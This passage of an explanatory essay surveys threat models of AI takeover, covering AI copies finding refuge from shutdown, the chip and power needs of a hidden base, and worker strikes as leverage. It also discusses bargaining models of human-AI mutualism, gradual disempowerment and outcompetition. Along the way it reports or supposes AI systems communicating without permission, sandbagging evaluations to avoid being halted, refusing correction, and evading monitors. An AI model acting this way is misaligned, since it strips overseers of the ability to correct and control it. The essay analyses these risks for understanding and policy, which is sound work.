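The copies might also fail to cooperate. A third critic argued that anything that helps AI systems trust one another would probably help people monitor them too. If AI systems plotted by email, for instance, an investigator could pretend to be one of them and ask about the plan. Karnofsky replied that he was only asking what would happen if AI systems were aimed at defeating humanity.

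OpenAI's agents gave some evidence on this in 2026, when they kept communicating without permission for weeks after staff first noticed. But these agents all worked on one company's tests, and systems built by rival companies for different purposes might find it much harder to trust one another.

### Finding somewhere safe from shutdown

Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug the servers, but he thinks a large AI population could probably find machines that people wouldn't shut down. Human allies might rent servers in their own names, or a government might offer protection in return for help. AI systems might also appear to be doing their normal work for a company while using its servers for something else. If the AIs' base had weapons and human supporters, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

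Keeping the number of AI copies low wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI from taking power. Cold Takes quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with plenty of computing power and few AI systems using it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped and found allies could multiply quickly by renting ordinary servers.

A refuge would still need chips and power. If each H100 ran four copies, a thousand chips could run 4,000 copies on about 700 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could plausibly supply. A hundred million copies would need 25 million chips and 17.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of 17 large nuclear reactors. Carlsmith notes that activities such as manufacturing often require infrastructure that people would notice. A small group of copies could therefore hide fairly easily, but it would have much more trouble hiding the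 industry it needed in order to grow.

### Why needing workers makes a takeover harder

An AI that depends on people has to keep a large and varied workforce on the job. Understanding AI points out that few if any robots can repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI could threaten or deceive some of the people it relied on, but it would need most of them, in many countries, to keep turning up for work.

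This would also slow the AI down. In the debate that produced the Stalin comparison, the more sceptical participant argued that an AI without its own industry couldn't simply escape and attack, because it would have to stay close to the companies whose data centres it needed, where monitoring might catch it. A sudden attack could also break the trade that supplied its chips. Another sceptic thought an AI couldn't safely wait ten years either, because people would meanwhile build other powerful AI systems, one of which might defeat it.

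Governments, like workers, can refuse to cooperate. The Dutch government, for example, could stop ASML from servicing its machines abroad. Countries that all sell the same thing have much less leverage, because the AI can buy from any one that agrees.

Chokepoints in the workforce can help either humans or an AI. If a few hundred engineers do work that nobody else can do, they could stop an industry by agreeing to stop work. But an AI would also have only a few hundred people to bribe or threaten. If the work is spread across millions of people, they are harder to bribe or threaten but also harder to organise.

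Carlsmith thinks people might well manage to contain AI systems that seek power, especially if early failures are small. Serious incidents could lead to product recalls, new laws or international bans. Countries have held back from some technologies, including human cloning, and several built fewer nuclear power stations after accidents. Climate change is a less encouraging example, because scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and people still haven't solved the problem. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%.

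### When can workers refuse?

A mass refusal by workers is likely to work only if they know whom or what they are serving, can act together, and hold out for longer than the AI can manage without them. The AI must also be unable to replace them with other people or machines.

Germany's general strike of March 1920 shows how powerful a refusal to cooperate can be under these conditions. On 13 March, soldiers marched into Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor. The elected government fled. Trade unions and Social Democrats called a general strike, and about 12 million people joined. Berlin lost its trams, newspapers and most of its electricity. Many civil servants refused to follow Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. His government threatened to execute strike leaders, but the strike continued and Kapp gave up on 17 March.

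| Condition | Germany in 1920 | An AI taking power |
|---|---|---|
| Workers know whom they serve | Kapp publicly declared himself chancellor | They might think they still worked for an ordinary company |
| They can act together | Unions had millions of members in one country | They live in many countries, and the AI might read or block their messages |
| They can hold out long enough | Kapp fell within five days | An AI could feel a power cut within days, but a halt in chip production might take years to matter |
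| Nobody can replace them | An emergency corps was far too small to do the strikers' jobs | Robots can't do most of the work yet, though workers elsewhere could do some of it |

Kapp failed partly because of the strike, but he had also prepared badly, and much of the army waited to see who would win. Strikers lost four days of wages, and in the Ruhr, an industrial region, the strike grew into an armed uprising. Troops killed more than a thousand people when they put it down.

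An AI could avoid Kapp's most obvious mistake by never announcing that it was in charge. Kapp needed officials to recognise him as chancellor, but an AI might only need them to keep doing their normal jobs. If it gave orders through a company's managers or a government's ministers, workers might not realise there was anything to refuse. Even those who suspected the truth would have to persuade colleagues who had seen nothing unusual.

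If people did find out, electricity workers would be in the strongest position. Chip workers would have to strike for years, because installed chips wear out slowly. Electricity workers could disconnect data centres while still supplying hospitals and homes, which would be much easier to sustain than a general strike. They would still need someone to stop the backup generators. A site with its own power station could also keep running if its staff stayed at work, or if the AI had robots to replace them.

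## What happens to human bargaining power once AI stops needing people?

Striking would no longer give people leverage once robots could do their work. People could still do well if they remained able to hurt the AI, if AI systems cared about them, or if the law protected them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models mathematically when each of these would be enough. In biology, mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Mohseni argues that growing AI capability defeats the common hope that humans and AI will have such a relationship because each will need the other, whatever the AI cares about.

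This is a recent preprint by a single author, so other researchers have had little time to look for mistakes. Mohseni used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help with the mathematics and writing, and reviewed the proofs independently. The main result takes only a few lines of algebra, which readers can check.

### What a bargain guarantees

Bargaining theory studies how two parties divide the gains from an agreement. Each party's disagreement point is what it would have if they failed to agree. Neither will accept less than that, but bargaining doesn't guarantee them any more. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over their disagreement points.

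Suppose two farmers each earn $20 a day alone, or $50 between them if they share a well. Under Nash's rule, they share the well and earn $25 each. Now suppose one farmer hires a gang that will take $15 a day from the other unless they reach a deal. Without a deal, they would now earn $35 and $5, which are their new disagreement points. Sharing the well still adds $10 to their total earnings, so each gets $5 more and they end up with $40 and $10. The poorer farmer accepts because $10 is better than $5, even though she could earn $20 alone if there were no threat.

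If an AI could take much of people's land and energy when negotiations failed, people might accept a peaceful deal that left them poorer than they were before AI existed. Disagreement wouldn't have to involve a war or even a negotiation. The two sides could just stop cooperating and compete for the same electricity.

### The quantities in the model

Mohseni models humanity and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest.

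| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Human productivity | *s* | How much people can do with their resources (1 before AI, higher afterwards) |
| Needed share | *x_h* | The share that makes people as well off as they were before AI |
| Capability | κ | The AI's output per unit of resources |
| Independence | θ | The fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people |
| Alignment | α | The weight the AI puts on people's welfare, from 0 (none) to 1 (it cares about nothing else) |
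| AI's cost of conflict | γ | The output people could destroy if there were no deal, as a fraction of the most the AI could produce |
| People's cost of conflict | δ | The fraction of their former welfare that people would lose if there were no deal |
| AI's bargaining power | *p* | Other advantages, such as patience and speed, on a scale from 0 to 1 |

In Mohseni's calculations, people's welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is their productivity relative to before AI. Each extra bit of resources helps them less than the last. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. With AI's help, they can reach the same welfare with a share of 1/*s*, which is a quarter of the resources if AI makes them four times as productive.

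The AI also has to leave people enough to keep them working. If it leaves them less than this upkeep share, its productivity falls to the fraction θ.

### How much leverage is enough?

Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all, so α is 0. With all the resources and no human help, it would produce θκ. If it gave people a share *x* and they worked for it, it would produce κ(1 − *x*). It therefore gains from the deal only if *x* is less than 1 − θ, which measures how much it depends on people.

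If people could also destroy γκ of its output, refusing a deal would leave the AI with only κ(θ − γ). It would then accept any *x* below (1 − θ) + γ. People need at least *x_h*, so an AI that doesn't care about them can leave them as well off as before only if

(1 − θ) + γ > *x_h*.

In other words, the AI's dependence on people plus the losses they can impose on it must exceed the share they need. The table shows examples with *s* = 4, which means people need a share of 0.25.

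| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most the AI would give up | Can people match their former welfare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | No, but only just |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Yes |

Trade alone can be enough only while the AI's independence is below 0.75. Once the AI is fully independent, people must be able to destroy more than a quarter of its output.

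Capability appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a more capable AI would give up the same share as a less capable one if both needed people equally. But capability can still matter by changing γ, the fraction of the AI's output that people can threaten to destroy. If people can destroy three units, γ is 0.3 when the AI could produce ten units and 0.03 when it could produce a hundred.

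A deal that rests mainly on threats is also less secure. In the rows with a positive γ, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist, so Mohseni doesn't count these relationships as mutualism. An AI in that position would have a strong reason to look for a way to disarm people.

If several AIs competed for human workers, they would bid the human share up to 1 − θ but no higher, because beyond that workers would cost more than they added. With an independence (θ) of 0.9, people would get a share of at most 0.10. Copies of the same model might not compete with each other at all.

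### Would comparative advantage keep people employed?

Many economists would object that people can find well-paid work even if AI is better than them at everything. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) bases this argument on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains when each worker does the work for which they give up the least in other opportunities.

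In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the computing power as a doctor would waste $1,000, so it makes sense to hire the human. Smith argues that this will remain true however much computing power there is, because a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for it.

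The example is correct, but it shows only that people would add something. Total output is $2,200 with the human doctor and $2,000 without, so the human adds about 9% of the total. In Mohseni's terms, independence (θ) is roughly 0.91, far above the limit of 0.75. Mohseni replies to Smith that comparative advantage shows θ is below 1, but people need their contribution to be worth more than the share they live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay above some minimum.

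Smith also expects high wages partly because people in a very rich society would happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor. This assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. One of his worries is that AI systems might demand ownership of their own means of production. If they got it, the richest customers would be AI systems, which don't need doctors or haircuts.

Smith also recognises that comparative advantage might not protect people unless something other than energy, such as the difficulty of making chips, limits the supply of AI. If its owners could turn energy into more AI easily enough, they might bid up energy prices until people couldn't afford food. Something like this happened to horses, which were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but people had better uses for the stables and the time spent looking after them. When Smith reposted *Plentiful, high-paying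 jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he said the essay could be read as a case for limiting the land and energy that data centres use. His view is therefore closer to Mohseni's than the title suggests, although he thinks governments would probably step in.

Mohseni gives a similar example from biology. Mitochondria, which supply energy to animal and plant cells, have survived for a very long time inside much larger partners. But a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had performed.

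### Losing out to an AI that still needs people

Even an AI that needs people might leave them worse off than before. The main condition shows when a good deal is possible, but bargaining power determines whether people get it.

Suppose an AI would produce nothing without people, so θ is 0. Suppose also that *s* is 4, that people would lose half their former welfare if there were no deal, and that they need 0.05 of the resources to keep working. Nash's rule, adjusted for bargaining power, then gives these results:

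| AI's bargaining power | People's share | Welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (equal) | 0.40 | 26% higher |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 21% lower |
| Close to 1 | 0.095 | 50% lower |

In the bottom row, people get only their disagreement point. Even if conflict would leave them worse off than that, the AI would still give them the 0.05, because it needs them to be able to work.

Mohseni models a hypothetical transition in which an AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise, as does the harm that conflict would do to people. Human productivity is set at 3, so trade could keep people as well off as before until independence reached 0.67. But they become worse off when independence is only about 0.34, because the AI's bargaining power has grown too much. The path is invented, so its dates and numbers aren't forecasts, but it shows that people who track only how much AI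 depends on them could miss the point at which they start to lose out.

Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values across wide ranges. People had enough leverage for a good deal to be possible in 62% of them, but got one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they don't show how likely either outcome is.

### Only a chokepoint gives its holder leverage

People may also compete against one another. Suppose an AI would pay up to $1,000 an hour for a team of technicians. Two identical teams want the job, and the one it doesn't hire will make only $50 an hour. If one team asks for $500, the other can ask for $490. They keep undercutting each other until the price falls to $50, even though the AI badly needs one of them.

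Mohseni proves that when the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only its disagreement point, which is what it would have with no deal, however much the AI depends on the input. A group has leverage only if it controls a chokepoint, either alone or in a coalition whose members won't undercut one another. This helps explain why Germany's unions could bring down Kapp when no single group of workers could have.

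Control of compute could therefore protect only some people. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls what the AI needs. Even with no alignment, this group remains better off than before until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. For the rest of the population to be better off, the AI needs an alignment of 0.81 when its independence is only 0.5, so most of humanity might have to rely on the generosity of the chip owners.

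However, Mohseni assumes in this example that the rest of the population has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more in a conflict. If the two groups were equal in both respects, the rest of the population would need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The undercutting result gives a good reason to expect them to have weaker bargaining power, but the size of the gap comes from the numbers Mohseni chose.

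### Promises from a party that is getting stronger

If people know that AI will soon need them less, they could stop its development while they still have some power. This could leave both sides worse off, because a more capable AI might produce enough to benefit everyone. The AI could offer people a generous share in return for letting development continue, but once it was stronger, it would have no reason to honour the offer. Political scientists call this a commitment problem and use it to explain why a declining country might start a war that both sides would prefer to avoid.

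Mohseni's version has two periods. After the first, people can halt AI development and keep the current deal, or continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later deal to be worse. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit to a future share, people would never halt when continuing could benefit both sides.

Without such a commitment, people can wastefully halt a moderately aligned AI in more cases than one that doesn't care about them at all. Mohseni works through an example with many combinations of later independence and bargaining power. People halt wastefully in 65% of these combinations if alignment is 0, 86% if it is 0.8, and none if it is 0.998 or more. An AI with an alignment of 0.8 already gives people everything in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

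Any commitment would have to bind an AI that might later find a way around it. The terms would also depend on who was stronger when they were negotiated, so people would probably get the best terms by negotiating early.

People would also need to know how capable the AI is. If they plan to halt any highly capable AI, such an AI has a reason to underperform on their tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch 60% of attempts to hide. Hiding then has an expected benefit of 4, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks amount to less than that. This applies to an aligned AI too, if it values continuing, so catching an AI hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned. Mohseni's proof assumes that highly capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people wouldn't trust a low score.

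### How much would an independent AI have to care?

Now suppose the AI is fully independent (θ = 1) and people can't impose any cost on it (γ = 0). They can keep their former welfare only if the AI cares about them. To give people the share they need, it has to sacrifice κ × *x_h* of its own output, and in return people get their former welfare of 0.63. It weighs its own output by 1 − α and people's welfare by α, so it will do this willingly only if

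α > κ*x_h* / (κ*x_h* + 0.63).

With *s* = 4 and a capability of 10, the AI gives up 2.5 units of output, and the minimum alignment is about 0.80. At a capability of 100, it gives up 25 units, and the minimum is about 0.975. These are lower limits however the two sides bargain. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, the required alignment rises to about 0.87 at a capability of 10 and 0.986 at a capability of 100.

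An alignment of 0.80 depends on the units used to measure the AI's output and people's welfare, so it doesn't mean that the AI shares 80% of human values. Nobody knows how to measure either quantity in a real system. In Mohseni's model, the minimum alignment approaches 1 as capability grows, whatever the units, provided that the AI's goals are insatiable. Insatiable here means that as the AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from an extra unit of resources grows without limit relative to what people would get from the same unit.

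An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as possible might be insatiable. One that wanted to run a single laboratory well would not be, because it would eventually have all the equipment it could use. Across the same 16,384 combinations, no case with satiable goals needed an alignment of 0.9 or more.

Economic growth could also keep the minimum alignment down. If capability rises from 10 to 100 but human productivity rises from 4 to 40, people need only 0.025 of the resources, and the minimum stays at about 0.80. Mohseni doubts that this could continue indefinitely, because people will always need some land, food and energy. Needing few resources also wouldn't protect people by itself, because an AI that cares nothing for them has no reason to give them even 0.025.

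An AI also has to care about the right thing. If training teaches it to care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare, such as how satisfied people say they are, some of that care is wasted. With an alignment of 0.8 and a stand-in that is only half sensitive to people's real welfare, the AI behaves as if its alignment were 0.67, which is below the minimum at a capability of 10.

### Generous AIs might lose ground

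An AI that gives away a quarter of its resources has less left for growth than one that keeps everything. Mohseni shows that if AI variants grow in proportion to what they keep, selfish ones will spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the generous ones' gifts. Suppose monitors catch 40% of selfish variants and take half their resources. The expected penalty is 20% of a variant's resources, so one that saves 25% by giving people nothing still grows faster on average.

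If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, the outcome depends on how common selfish variants are. With 90% detection at the start and the same penalty, selfish variants die out if they make up less than 44% of the population. Above 44%, they take over because there are too few honest monitors to stop them.

A single generous AI wouldn't solve the problem either. If the others left the giving to it, its share of the world's resources would shrink. But selfishness might be a disadvantage while developers decide which models to copy and customers decide which to use. Mohseni counts both decisions as possible penalties for selfish AIs.

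### Would an independent AI leave people alone?

An AI that doesn't need people might have no reason to bother them. Barnett (2024) argues this in an exchange with readers of *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He thinks that as people lose influence, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. Similarly, hunter-gatherers almost never get in the way of a city dweller's plans, so the city dweller has no reason to fight them.

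Barnett considers the objection that AIs could kill people without meaning to, just as people kill many wild animals, for example by clearing forests. He expects people to fare better than wild animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and may be able to enhance their own abilities. AIs might also adopt a norm of protecting weaker agents, since each AI could one day be weaker than its successors.

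Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, δ is 0. The relationship would no longer be mutualism, but people would be as well off as before, even without a deal. So the disagreement is mostly about whether an AI would want what people have. An AI with insatiable goals would, and it could take land and energy just by outbidding people for them.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder problem in reply to Barnett. Suppose an AI could profit by secretly releasing a pandemic but offered not to in exchange for a large payment. Both sides would prefer this deal to a pandemic, but it is extortion, and another AI could make a bigger demand five minutes later. As people became weaker, the deals would get worse, until the AIs were offering people a painless death if they didn't resist.

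Barnett answered that even with some extortion, people would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much wealth. He expected them to have a comfortable retirement, but acknowledged that he hadn't fully defended this view. More wealth means the AI could provide that retirement with a smaller share of what it has, but in the bargaining model people are guaranteed only their disagreement point, which is what they would get without a deal, and Byrnes's extortionists could keep lowering that.

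Besides wealth, people may want to be able to correct an AI that goes wrong. An AI with modest goals might leave them their farms and still refuse correction, because a corrected AI might stop pursuing those goals. In Mohseni's example, people end up worse off than before unless the AI cares enough to accept correction. The AI must be more aligned when correction is more likely, because it then has more to lose by allowing it. This result doesn't depend on the AI having insatiable goals.

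### Could the law protect people?

In *Prefer law to values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) argued that people should worry less about what robots want and more about whether they obey the law. He compared living among vastly superior robots to retiring in a country where a retiree has few skills to offer but can live well on savings if the locals respect property rights. Hanson expected people to be safe if robots kept the peace with them through the same law they used among themselves.

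This argument is stronger than it may seem. If AIs needed property law to trade with one another, robbing people might make every AI wonder whether it would be next. The deterrent to breaking the law would then come from other AIs, so it wouldn't have to shrink as people became weaker.

But a law can protect some parties and exclude others. American slaveholders enforced contracts among themselves while denying enslaved people almost every right. AIs could similarly agree not to recognize human property rights. Mohseni points out that somebody has to enforce the law. If the enforcer is another AI, people's protection depends on how much that AI cares about them. If the law is a restriction built into the AI itself, it is a form of alignment.

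Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. They start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. A company that owns a misaligned AI wants to shut it down or reprogram it. This gives the AI a reason to resist, which gives people even more reason to shut it down.

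A promise of peace wouldn't prevent an attack, because after a successful one there would be nobody left to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would work, since people couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as AI became more capable. They prefer small, repeated trades, in which people might provide computing power, for example, and an AI might provide a cure for a cancer. Each trade is small enough for a court to enforce, and an attacker would lose all future trades.

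Suppose an AI could gain 10 by attacking or 2 a year by trading, and values each year's income 10% less than the previous year's. Trade is worth roughly 20 in total, so the AI does better by trading. If people become less useful and trade is worth only 0.5 a year, the total falls to about 5 and the AI does better by attacking. Mohseni's main criticism of the proposal is that trade no longer deters an attack once people become this much less useful. He notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

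The rights could still be useful before then. An AI that expects to be shut down anyway has nothing to lose, but one with property can be fined, which adds to the penalties people can impose on it. Fines only work if people still control the courts and the police. Property rights would also let an AI buy robots and power stations, making it less dependent on people. Salib and Goldstein argue that such self-empowerment is less dangerous than it seems, and that the law could punish it.

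### What Mohseni proves and what he assumes

| Claim | Status | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An uncaring AI leaves people as well off as before only if their leverage exceeds the share they need | Proved in the model | Real AI systems may not act like one party dividing a fixed stock of resources |
| Independence rises with capability | Assumed | People may keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do |
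| The cost people can impose shrinks relative to AI's output | Assumed | Some threats may grow along with AI |
| The alignment required approaches 1 | Proved only for insatiable goals | AI's goals may be satiable |
| Selfish variants spread unless penalties are large enough | Proved if variants that keep more resources grow faster | Developers may choose which variants grow |

The assumption that independence rises with capability seems reasonable in the long run, but on Lee's timeline AI could be extremely capable for decades while θ stayed below the limit. People might still lose out, because the AI's bargaining power could rise long before θ reached the limit.

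The assumption about threats is weaker, and it matters more for control of compute. A bomb that destroys one factory does proportionally less damage as the number of factories grows. But if people could switch off a third of the AI's chips, they would cut its output by about a third, however capable each chip had become. With *s* = 4, that threat would be enough to protect their former welfare even against a fully independent AI, if the AI couldn't stop them and believed they would carry it out.

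## How could humanity be outcompeted after losing its technological base?

A threat to switch off a third of an AI's chips is useful only while people can carry it out. Suppose they no longer can, because machines run the mines, factories and power stations and people have lost control of them. According to the outcompetition argument, even if the machines attacked no one, people could end up with too little to live on, just as a bakery can close because a bank offers its landlord twice the rent.

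### The steps of the argument

1. Human power rests on industry. People who can't produce fuel, fertiliser and weapons can't feed billions or defend their land. History supports this well.
2. AI systems can come to run that industry, either because companies automate it piece by piece or because people lose it in a war or collapse. Companies do automate whatever pays, but nobody has yet automated a whole supply chain, and informed forecasts differ by decades.
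3. People without industry have little to withhold and little to fight with. This mostly follows from the first two steps, provided that people can't cut off the chips either.
4. AI-run industry grows faster than industry that depends on human workers. This is a forecast, which Binder's calculations support.
5. Both kinds of industry need land, energy and materials from the same planet. That is a fact for now, although machines could also use deserts, the seabed or space.
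6. Nobody keeps enough of these resources back for people. This is an assumption, and most replies to the argument attack it.
7. The human share therefore shrinks until it no longer supports human life.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how people might lose their industry in a war. Two AI systems set themselves up as a new government and win with the support of a minority of people. The survivors have no power to investigate security matters, so they don't notice when the AI systems build enough robots to run an economy without them. The systems then harvest living things, including people, for materials and fuel. This scenario ends in deliberate killing, so it requires a more hostile AI than the slow route does. After a collapse with no victor, people and machines would both have to rebuild first.

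On the slow route nobody has to fight, and every step can make somebody money.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues describe this route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need human work to function, so a ruler who let everyone starve would soon have no army or revenue. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work. If machines did the work, that dependence would end, and people's votes and purchases might then count for less too.

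Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in another. A company that profits from replacing its staff with AI can spend some of the profit on lobbying against rules that would have protected those workers. AI-generated films and news could make the change feel normal. Managers and officials who refused to hand over work to AI would lose out to those who agreed.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, gives an example of this pressure. Two investment firms use equally good trading systems. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other just follows the recommendations. If the systems reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

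The example assumes that the systems work reliably. In 2012, faulty software at the American firm Knight Capital made unintended trades for about 45 minutes, costing the firm roughly $440 million. As long as systems still fail like this, a firm that checks its trades may outlast one that doesn't. The pressure to remove people becomes strong only when checking costs more than the mistakes it prevents, which will happen much sooner in some industries than in others.

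The economist Tyler Cowen isn't convinced by *Gradual Disempowerment*. He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects competing AI systems to check one another, since Chinese and American ones are unlikely to conspire. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require a conspiracy. Even if every AI system obeyed its user, each user would gain by letting it act without waiting for permission, and after enough people had done so, no human would be making the decisions.

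Mowshowitz is right about what the argument requires, but Cowen's point about competition still matters, because rival AI-run companies might court human customers and voters while people still had money and votes. Technical work might also help. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* disputed the claim that aligning individual systems can't solve the problem, and suggested that corrigible AI, which accepts correction, bears directly on it.

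### Companies that trade only with one another

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes a more industrial version in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In it, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't fall behind. Highly automated firms in mining, property, construction and utilities start trading mainly with one another, because they can close deals faster. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

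For years people have little to complain about, and because goods are cheap, nobody can show a court that consumers have been harmed. In one version of the story, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries then relax their rules to attract business and grow rich, and stricter countries follow them or lose influence. By the time people agree that something is wrong, shutting down the production web would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. The companies keep using up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people can no longer survive.

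(Critch also lists oxygen, which is a weak example. Burning every known reserve of fossil fuel would use up less than 1% of what is in the air.)

Critch adds to Kulveit's account a reason why stopping one company or fixing one AI system might change little. Critch compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking, and the one who left catches up. Similarly, if a government broke up the leading construction company, its rivals would take over the contracts.

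Shareholders need farmland and water too, so it is hard to see why companies that did what their owners wanted would destroy both. Critch's story explains the destruction by supposing that nobody really knows what the companies' software is pursuing, since its training rewarded productive business practices. Shareholders could also face the same problem as ordinary polluters. Each gains from their own company's output and bears only a tiny part of the damage, so they might all want a rule limiting the damage even though none of them would follow it alone.

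In replies to readers of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch estimated a 35% chance that people lose control of an early human-level AI and die out as a result, and a further 50% chance of extinction through gradual automation, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050. These numbers are one person's judgement, and readers challenged the reasoning. One thought that technology advanced enough to replace all of human industry would probably kill people sooner in some other way. Another pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power, so the hard part would be getting them to anticipate it.

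### Governments that don't need taxpayers

The Intelligence Curse, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that even obedient AI could leave most people without influence if its owners had no reason to share. It compares AI to oil. A government funded by income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax, while a government funded by oil gets no extra revenue from educating them.

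Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how differently autocracies with similar resource wealth can treat their people. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Oman's sultan expanded public services, and deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births between 1971 and 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and deaths of young children fell only from 263 to 109 per thousand.

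Drago and Laine cite political scientists who credit Oman's better result partly to its ruler's fear of revolt. They doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. Norway did better still, but it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil.

One proposal is to watch where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of it in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies rose towards those levels while income tax shrank, governments would have less financial reason to care about their citizens.

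Pensions are a problem for this account. Rich democracies spend huge sums on retired people who will never repay them through work, because retired people vote. Mowshowitz, who mostly agrees that people will lose influence, also doubts that paying taxes is what gives them a say. One reply consistent with The Intelligence Curse is that leaders can't have an economy or an army without their people, so even a retired voter benefits from living in a country that needs its workers and soldiers. No democracy has ever had to survive without needing workers or soldiers, so pensions don't show that one could.

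### Skills that nobody practises

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could remain numerous and prosperous while losing any real influence over civilisation's direction. It calls the loss permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain that influence. People often delegate work without losing control. For example, a company can sack its accountants and do the books itself if somebody there still knows how.

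Skills can disappear fairly quickly without anyone deciding to abandon them. Suppose an industry stops training new staff because machines are cheaper, and its workers are spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65. Half of them will have retired after 20 years and all of them after 40. Those still working in the meantime will be older on average and will have spent years watching machines do the job.

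There is some evidence that skills weaken even among people who are still working. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so busier clinics or different patients might explain some of the fall.

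Physical trades face less immediate danger because few robots can do them yet. But chip factories rely on unwritten knowledge that could gradually disappear as workers retire, and nobody would have a reason to train replacements while the machines ran well.

Even where people keep the skills to work without AI, giving it up can become unacceptable. MIRI imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, adopts AI and then saves 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to a standard that everybody recently accepted, but it would also mean letting 100 more patients die each week. MIRI also notes that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would kill people and cost tens of millions of dollars, so Americans who wanted to take part dimmed their lights for a minute instead.

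### A small share of a large economy

Suppose AI-run industry starts with a tenth of the world's output and grows 30% a year, while human-run industry grows 3% a year. The ratio of AI output to human output rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 26%, each year. AI starts at one-ninth of the human level, so the two are equal when 1.262^*t* = 9, after about nine years. AI has 99% of the total when 1.262^*t* = 9 × 99, after about 29 years.

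| Year | AI-run output | Human-run output | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 10 | 138 | 121 | 53% |
| 20 | 1,900 | 163 | 92% |
| 30 | 26,200 | 218 | 99.2% |

Human-run output never falls, and by year 30 it has more than doubled. If the population stayed the same, the average person would be more than twice as well off. AI's 99% share of total output does not in itself make people worse off.

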